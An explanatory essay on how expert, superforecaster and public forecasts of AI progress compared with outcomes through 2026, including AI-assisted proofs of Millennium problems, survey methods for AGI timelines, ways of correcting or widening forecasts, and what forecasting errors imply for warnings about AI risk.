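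The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Respondents saw an outdated figure, since OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The respondents also predicted how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium and a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy, and it did both. But they gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it also did. Many had argued that AI wouldn't invent new kinds of threat, and overlooked how much it could help people without expert training.

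### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), has surveyed specialists regularly since June 2025. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. The organizers put the same questions to about 60 superforecasters and to members of the public. A new model nearly overtook the panel's forecast for time horizons before the survey closed.

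In mid-2025 the panel's median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had given a middle estimate of 90% or more for 2030.

In late 2025 the panel predicted how AI would score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

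That miss is less impressive than it sounds because the section had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment on the institute's post. The four leading models had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, so four extra problems raised the score from 7% to 33%. Still, the gain took only a few weeks, and the experts had allowed five years for it.

### Todd's review of 18 months

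In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), who has also forecast for the panel, compares these and other predictions with what had happened by October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

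Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected FrontierMath scores to reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. Scores passed 32% before the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents had expected 40% for 2025, so accuracy depended heavily on which forecasters were asked. Of the five formal forecasts Todd discusses, three were within his stated ranges or looked likely to be, and two were much too low.

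He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier rate, so he often chose a number about halfway between what the two rates implied, but the faster rate continued. He also says he should have given more weight to the chance that progress would speed up further.

Todd had also misread low scores. He now says a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. On a log-odds scale, the equivalent rise from 10% ends at about 18.5%, close to his 20%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterward.

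His review covers a short period and a set of forecasts he picked himself. Many of those forecasts also depended on the same few models, so they were likely to be wrong together. But his main conclusion agrees with the results of the tournament and the panel, which other people compiled.

### Where forecasters were right or expected too much

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that it has had no large effect. These forecasts were easier than benchmark forecasts, since national output and employment usually change slowly. They still show that people can expect rapid progress in AI without expecting the whole economy to change at once. Forecasters slightly underestimated the use of AI at work. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

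*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people in the late 2020s, overestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months. An update in July put the figure at about 75%. The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

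### What people expected in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for solving each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six became a popular test of how capable AI could become.

In December 2024, an AI Impacts survey asked when AI would be able to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this rank. The median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054, according to Todd. The surveys count a task as feasible when a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. OpenAI got AI to solve such a problem in September 2026, so by that definition the task became feasible no later than September 2025, about nine months after the researchers answered.

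The expert panel's question required less of AI, which only had to solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving it. Assistance would count if most of five specialists agreed that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. The question was stricter about proof, because the Clay Institute would also have to report that someone had found a solution.

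That second condition makes early dates almost impossible. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the panel's report, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before recognizing a solution and also requires general acceptance by mathematicians. For a solution to count by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish it by the end of 2025. Recognition took seven years for the proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

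Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, had a stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). It required the AI to work on its own and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 people had answered it. The site had a separate question about when anyone would settle the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining Millennium problems.

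| Who forecast | When | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI can solve a problem of Millennium rank | Median of about 2054 |
| Expert panel | Mid-2025 | AI solves or substantially assists with a Millennium problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Mayland | 2025 | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by the end of 2027 |
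| Metaculus users | By June 2026 | AI does it independently, in a peer-reviewed journal | Median of December 2035 |
| Metaculus users | November 2026 | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 |

The panel's experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave more than 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

The 182 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* were more hopeful, giving a 58% chance of a solution, with or without AI. It is unclear when they last updated that figure.

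### The proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with a small part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can blow up. Smithsonian Magazine describes OpenAI's example as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step.

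About 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They ran on a model the company had not released. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the work started on August 28 and took 88 hours, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says it started on September 1. Axios also reports questions about how the proof relates to unpublished research by outside mathematicians.

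On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof by October 19.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20 with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster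 of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of his part in the work. He had a plan for combining two ideas that worked together in a much simpler version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline runs from one of OpenAI's announcements on October 6 to a proof of a more general hypothesis on November 16, 41 days later.

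This account probably satisfies the panel's test of substantial assistance, but it fails the Metaculus requirement that the AI work independently. The Navier–Stokes proof is a better candidate on independence, though people directed the agents there too. Under the Clay Institute's two-year rule, neither proof can earn recognition before the second half of 2028, so the panel's 2027 question will probably resolve as "no". The experts who gave it a low probability will then score well whether or not they foresaw AI's mathematical ability.

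### Why so few people expected it

Some forecasters used a base rate from human history. Mayland noted that the Millennium problems were about 100 years old on average and that mathematicians had solved only one. But that rate describes what people achieve with the time they have, so it couldn't show what thousands of AI agents would achieve. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, as many as one person working full-time for 440 years, although an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's.

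Others doubted that AI's success on tests would carry over to research. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said experts were fairly sure that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. That may well be true, but it makes a distant date for a solution likely only if AI is bad at finding such connections, and by Alpöge's account Claude was very good at it.

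A statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast more than anything else. In early 2025 Hassabis said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or publicity. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, and was surprised that others hadn't given the statement more weight. Hassabis was only a few months off, although a competitor solved one first.

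Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was also one of the few people who predicted such progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". These two cases don't show that company leaders are reliable in general, because people most easily remember the leaders' optimistic forecasts when they come true. Todd's broader comparison is better evidence that company leaders' forecasts of AI progress deserve some weight.

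Outsiders also lacked relevant information. Alpöge and Buckmaster were already working on their own Navier–Stokes proof when OpenAI announced one, and OpenAI's model was not public. A forecaster who knew of both efforts would have had good reason to expect a solution soon.

Secrecy can't explain the forecasts made in October and November, after everyone had seen the earlier results. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that Tao suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis about a month before the proof. The Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s in July and was still 2035 a few days before the proof. Mowshowitz thinks users' real estimate was probably somewhat earlier, because many don't keep their forecasts up to date.

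Forecasts over shorter periods are harder to fault. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that someone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and one such solution is weak evidence against that forecast. Claude was far more confident when asked about the Riemann hypothesis. It gave a 0.05% chance of a solution within a 40-day period and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

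The Riemann hypothesis may also have been easier to prove than mathematicians had thought. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had written more than 900 pages toward a separate proof without AI, although he says the manuscript is far from ready. If people were also getting close, the proof is slightly weaker evidence of what AI can do. Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, who warns of danger from advanced AI. Soares accepts that the problem may have been easier than expected, but says that finding much more efficient AI methods might be easier than expected too.

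### A jump or a faster trend

An advance can far exceed expert forecasts without rising much above the trend in earlier results. FrontierMath has enough scores for a rough check of this on the log-odds scale.

| Date | Best FrontierMath score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19% | −1.45 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.38 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.75 |

The log-odds rose by 1.07 in the first eight and a half months and by 3.13 in about the same time afterward, nearly three times as fast. At the earlier rate, the later gain would have taken about 2.1 years instead of 0.7, so by AI Impacts' formula the September score was about 1.4 years ahead of its trend. If the earlier trend starts from the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024, the score was about 3.3 years ahead. Both figures are well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

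The experts would have been badly wrong about FrontierMath even if progress had not sped up again after 2025. At that year's slower rate, the score would have reached 75% around the end of 2026, four years before the panel's date.

But nobody could have made that calculation in mid-2025, when the panel answered. The scores available then were 2% in late 2024 and 19% in April. Extending that trend on the log-odds scale gives 75% before the end of 2025, which is much too early. The panelists had good reason to distrust such a short and erratic record, though their own forecast turned out to be worse.

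Other measures, including the accelerations that Epoch AI and METR found, also suggest a faster trend rather than a single leap. Todd's account of his own errors fits this well, since he was mainly wrong about which of two rates would continue.

The count of solved problems looks much more abrupt. People had solved one Millennium problem in 26 years, and then two more were solved within eleven weeks. One earlier solution isn't enough to define a trend, so AI Impacts' formula isn't useful here. The most likely explanation is a threshold like the one airplanes crossed in 1919. AI systems were getting better at mathematics throughout 2025, but they couldn't add to the count until they could finish a whole proof.

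In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Navier–Stokes followed in September, hundreds of other problems in October and the Riemann hypothesis in November. The Erdős result gave four months' warning that someone watching only the Millennium problems would have missed.

There may still have been a real jump inside OpenAI. The company described the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from running 10,000 copies of it. The early successes could also have been on problems that happened to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as the result to watch for.

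Traders revised their forecasts for the remaining problems almost immediately after the Riemann proof. Within about a week, the price on a prediction market implied a better than even chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5%. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Mowshowitz called the change an overreaction, but he also thought 5% had been too low.

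## How far to discount an expert judgment on AI

Experts' forecasts about AI and mathematics were so poor that some readers may want to correct their other forecasts too, especially their dates for AI that could do almost all human work. Anyone doing so should first check exactly what the experts were asked, because the wording of a question can move the answer by decades.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

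*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reports a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For every occupation, the equivalent date is 2116. Both questions asked when this would be possible, not when employers would do it. Because an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

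Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

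The survey also asked each question in two forms. Half the respondents gave a probability for a set number of years, and the other half gave a number of years for a set probability. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years (by 2057), and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17 years (by 2040). Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the survey gave them equal weight.

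### How averaging moves the date

Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance in five years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) to see how much these steps affect the result.

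The curves sometimes fit badly, because they have only two adjustable numbers and can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve turned into 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched every point, the combined result barely changed.

The method of combining people's answers matters much more. When researchers estimated the chance that all occupations would be automated within 50 years, the mean answer was about 25% but the median was 10%, because a minority gave high figures. For dates far in the future, a minority who think full automation will probably never happen lower the mean.

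| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The same survey could therefore be summarized with 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better way to combine answers, so 2073 shouldn't replace the other dates as a correction. He recommends quoting two points from the last row instead of a single year. Even those don't show how much researchers disagree, since the middle half of them gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance for 2048. Of the seven academic articles he found that quoted either result, six gave only the one for tasks, so readers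 mostly see the earliest date.

### What the 2050 median means

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a newer forecast in April and May 2026, with a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

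The question asked when most panelists would agree that such a system existed, rather than when it would exist, on the assumption that they would agree before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of that. Together, the two answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. On the same assumption, the panel gave a 75% chance by 2065, so a straight line between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% around 2057. These estimates are rough because the medians may come from different people. Indirect questions like this are also easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post announcing the panel, needed revision after an error about one of them.

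Prediction markets and models based on computing power give earlier dates. Their central estimates fall in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models.

Some well-known dates are the forecasters' single most likely year, not their median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. If 2027 had a 15% chance and every other year had less, 2027 would be the most likely year, but AGI would probably arrive in some other year.

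### Correcting a date with past errors

The simplest correction starts from past forecasts that have come true:

correction ratio = actual wait ÷ predicted wait

A ratio of 0.5 means something took half as long as forecasters expected. Multiplying a new forecast's predicted wait by the ratio corrects it. The panel's predicted date, 2050, was about 24 years away when the panel answered, so a ratio of 0.5 would change it to 2038.

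The table applies this to eight forecasts about AI. Where only the latest possible date of an event is known, the ratio is a maximum.

| Forecast | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Ratio | "Corrected" AGI date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, late 2025: 33% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | 5 | a few weeks | about 0.02 | 2026 |
| Researchers, 2024: a mathematical problem of Millennium rank | 29 | at most 1.8 | 0.06 | 2027 |
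| Expert panel, 2025: 75% on FrontierMath | 5.5 | at most 1.2 | 0.2 | 2031 |
| Researchers, 2016: matching the best Putnam students | 34 | at most 10 | 0.3 | 2033 |
| Researchers, 2016: high-school essays | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 2043 |
| Researchers, 2016: translation | 8 | about 8 | 1 | 2050 |
| *AI 2027*: a year of progress | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2062 |
| Herbert Simon, 1957: world chess champion | 10 | 40 | 4 | 2122 |

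The answers cover almost a century. Averaging them doesn't help, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary mean of the eight ratios is 0.97, which leaves the date at about 2050. The median is 0.5, which gives 2038. The geometric mean, which counts arrival in half the predicted time and arrival in twice the predicted time as equal and opposite errors, is 0.37, which gives 2035.

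The inputs are also uncertain. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, dates the chess forecast to 1958, which makes its ratio 3.9 and hardly changes the result. Adding or dropping a forecast matters more. Without the chess forecast, the ordinary mean falls to 0.54 and the resulting date moves to 2039.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

The larger problem is that forecasts of distant events can be scored early only if the events come early. Suppose an expert predicted in 2016 that six inventions would all arrive in 2036, and they arrive in 2020, 2024, 2032, 2040, 2048 and 2052. Three come early and three come late, and the average wait is 20 years, as the expert predicted.

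Someone checking in 2026 can see only the inventions of 2020 and 2024. Their ratios are 0.2 and 0.4, so the expert appears to overestimate waits more than threefold. Correcting the other four forecasts by the average ratio of 0.3 would move them all to 2022, which has already passed.

| Year of the check | Inventions so far | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 2034 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 2042 | 4 | 0.65 |
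| 2052 | 6 | 1.00 |

The expert is equally good throughout. More generally, if an event has already happened, its ratio can't be higher than

years since the forecast ÷ predicted wait

The researchers had forecast a 29-year wait for the solution of a problem of Millennium rank, and that forecast was two years old in December 2026. Any solution by then was bound to give a ratio of actual to predicted wait of 0.07 or less. The forecast was still badly wrong, but such a low ratio is almost no evidence of how wrong the same researchers are about events that haven't happened yet.

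Forecasts with short deadlines have the reverse problem, because they can fail publicly as soon as the deadline passes. The Archive lists only predictions that have failed or are still open. AI Forecast Ledger counts one success among five settled forecasts and excludes six that are still open. One of the five is Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The same prediction for 2060 can't yet be marked as too early.

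One partial remedy is to keep open forecasts in the count as "at least" figures. As of 2026, all four missing inventions have already taken more than ten of the predicted 20 years, so each ratio will be above 0.5. That puts the median of all six above 0.5, a much less dramatic figure than 0.3.

It's better to use questions with a fixed date, such as what a benchmark score will be at the end of 2025, because all answers are scored on the same day, whether they were too high or too low. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI on questions like this, so the bias toward early events doesn't explain all the evidence against them. But those questions covered only the next few years and were mostly about tests.

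Applying an old ratio can also correct an error that forecasters have already corrected. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their forecasts for 32 individual tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. On the expert panel, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% in mid-2025 to 53% in spring 2026. Applying a ratio from 2016 or 2024 on top of such revisions would count some of the same evidence twice.

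### Signs of a better forecast

Readers can instead judge each forecast by its reasoning, and give more trust to one that offers a mechanism other people can check. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better). The best AI system, run in October 2025, was 0.017 behind superforecasters, and AI had improved by 0.015 over the previous year. At that rate, AI would catch up in a little over a year. The institute put parity at November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. Several systems had reached parity by July 2026, within that range and a few months before the central date.

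The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* quotes two well-known commentators on when AI would match top forecasters. Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen was much closer, but one good prediction is weak evidence that his next will be good too.

An expert who has used the newest systems also deserves more weight on questions close to current evidence, such as next year's score on a test, than on predictions of AGI. A test prediction can start from this year's score and the recent rate of improvement. Predicting AGI requires guessing which of today's obstacles will last, and there is no comparable score to start from because no benchmark tests every non-physical occupation.

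A forecaster's scored record is useful only for similar questions. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a detailed forecast of the following five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits him with foreseeing chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, and with roughly predicting the size of the largest training run of 2024. But he also expected the internet to split into ideological blocs, which didn't happen, and a surge of AI propaganda, which he says was smaller than he had feared. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would centralize its AI companies by mid-2026. Superforecasters had the opposite problem in 2022, when their good record on politics didn't carry over to AI.

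Nobody has a scored record of forecasting AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of settled forecasts as a main weakness of the whole field. They also report that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

Experts should also be able to name what would change their minds, because an expert who would give the same answer whatever AI did next year isn't relying on evidence about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which superforecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. They gave 8%, or 18% assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Someone who disagrees with them now knows one development that would raise their estimate, and by how much.

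### What combining forecasts can fix

Averaging several forecasts usually beats picking one. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast clearly beat a typical participant's, but it did not clearly beat a simple extension of the trend.

Both results make sense if each forecaster's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is personal. For the average of *n* forecasts with unrelated personal errors,

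expected squared error = (shared error)² + (typical personal error)² ÷ *n*

Suppose everyone's date is ten years too late, with personal errors of about 20 years on top. One person's typical error is then about 22 years. Averaging 100 people's dates cuts it to just over ten years, but adding a million more people would never bring it below ten. The panel's forecast for FrontierMath had a similar shared error, because most members guessed too low.

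Adding weak forecasters can make a group worse. Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots together scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while all 274 bots together scored 12.08 points below them.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-range questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached the same conclusion about several more systems. In the Wilson comparison, the professionals' lead over the ten best bots fell from about 20 points in spring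 2025 to 0.26, which is far too small to tell from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The ForecastBench result has some weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimates how they would do on newer questions. Some questions come with a price from a betting or forecasting site, which an AI can copy. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that many questions can be settled with sports or climate records and don't resemble the unfamiliar problems clients bring. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this argument, but its examples are real, including a question about whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo.

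None of this tests a forecast for 2050. All 297 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest concerned events that would be settled by May of that year. Nobody can quickly check whether the same skill extends to decades. AI systems have also already shared people's blind spot about AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. He also reports that, about a year earlier, AI did noticeably worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Long-range forecasts often depend on chains of such conditions.

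AI systems that make forecasts are still useful for predicting developments that would come before AGI. A reader could ask one how likely AI is to complete month-long research projects by the end of next year, then check the answer in time to revise a forecast for AGI. If a human expert and an AI system both give 2050 as the date for AGI, they may just be relying on the same surveys, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

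### The case against discounting

The table of ratios shows the danger of correcting experts at all. Someone could cite the mathematics forecast to argue for AGI in 2027, or the chess forecast to argue for 2122, and in either case claim to be learning from the experts' mistakes. Because this kind of correction can produce any date, it gives no reason to believe one date over another.

How far to discount an expert's judgment also depends on what would replace it. The panel's experts forecast much too low on FrontierMath, but the public forecast even lower, so a reader who trusted the public instead would have been further off. Todd found the same order in his wider comparison. His rule for company leaders corrects in the opposite direction, stretching their "six months" to as much as 18.

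This argument is strong against replacing expert opinion with a hunch but weaker against replacing it with a trend forecast, since rules that extrapolate past trends did well in the 2022 tournament. However, there is no agreed measure of AGI to extrapolate.

### Wider ranges instead of a fixed shift

The evidence for a wider range is stronger than the evidence for any new central date. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, the panel's middle estimates are a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those are waits of 13 and 39 years, with a median of 24. Experts' ranges are often too narrow. In the British COVID-19 survey, only 36% of the ranges for deaths contained the actual number, instead of the intended 75%. If such errors follow a bell curve, the ranges needed to be about two and a half times as wide.

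One can widen a range of waiting times without moving its center by using

new edge = median × (old edge ÷ median)^*f*

where *f* is how many times wider the range should be on a logarithmic scale. With *f* at 2, the waits become about 7 and 63 years, so the range runs from 2033 to 2089. The choice of 2 is a judgment, since a pandemic is a poor guide to AI, and the upper end depends heavily on the assumption that AGI comes before 2100. But widening takes the experts' errors seriously without assuming that they all point one way.

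A shift toward earlier dates is easier to defend for benchmark scores a year or two ahead. Forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low on these questions, which would have revealed guesses that were too high just as quickly. Even there, the recent trend is a better guide to the size of the shift than an average of old ratios. For AGI, the wider range already makes early dates more likely. On the panel's own figures, the overall chance of AGI reaches 20% only in 2039. With the wider range, it reaches 20% by 2033.

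## What the record implies for warnings of AI danger

Widening the range raises the probability that AGI will arrive in the early 2030s, but not the probability that it will do harm. Warnings about AI usually claim both that a capability may come sooner than experts say and that it will be dangerous. Past expert misses support the first claim but not the second, since an advance can surprise nearly everyone and be harmless, as the copper-oxide superconductors were. Fission also surprised physicists, but they soon worked out from the energy and neutrons it released that it might be used to make a bomb.

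### How timing and harm are connected

The two claims can be written as a product:

chance of harm by a date = chance that the capability arrives by then × chance of harm if it does

Suppose someone thinks a capability has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does. The overall risk is 1%. After looking at the record of misses, they might raise the 20% to 40%, which doubles the risk to 2%. To change the 5%, they would need separate evidence about how the systems behave, what people could do with them and how well safeguards work.

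An early arrival can also make harm more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' answers imply that a deadly global catastrophe from AI is five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. If the risk is 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40% raises the overall risk from 1.8% to 2.6%. So anyone who accepts the experts' view of harm should worry somewhat more after seeing that they expected advances to come later than they did. But the factor of five is also a judgment, and nobody can check it yet.

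In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions with known outcomes and compared the groups' beliefs about long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these beliefs were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The superforecasters' larger errors on AI benchmarks therefore don't show that the specialists are right about extinction.

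This was a weak test, because only some of the 38 questions concerned AI and the groups of participants differed so little in accuracy that a modest link could have gone undetected. More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### The fire alarm argument

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near before preparing for it. He said that when researchers call something decades away, they often mean only that they can't see how to do it with their present tools, and that they may feel the same way until shortly before it happens. His examples included the doubtful stories about Fermi and Wilbur Wright, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He added that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed team is ready,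 so everyone else has even less warning.

Yudkowsky described a conference panel at which most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that most confident claims that AGI was far off didn't come from any model of how the field would progress.

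Yudkowsky points out that visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm, yet people often leave only for the alarm. It works because everyone knows that the others hear it too, so nobody fears looking foolish by leaving. Advances in AI, however, are always open to argument. When a computer beat the world chess champion, people learned something about AI but also learned that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought. He expected similar disputes over every later advance, and therefore no agreed signal before AGI itself.

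His evidence about how groups react came from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, published in 1968. They let smoke through a vent into a room where students at Columbia University were filling in questionnaires, and waited up to six minutes for someone to report it.

| Who was in the room | Trials | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 18 (75%) |
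| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Three students | 8 | 3 (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Yudkowsky attributed the difference mainly to fear of embarrassment. But students who hadn't reported the smoke told the experimenters afterward that they had decided there was no fire. They suggested it was steam, smog or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. The other people's calm seems to have changed what these students believed as well as what they were willing to do.

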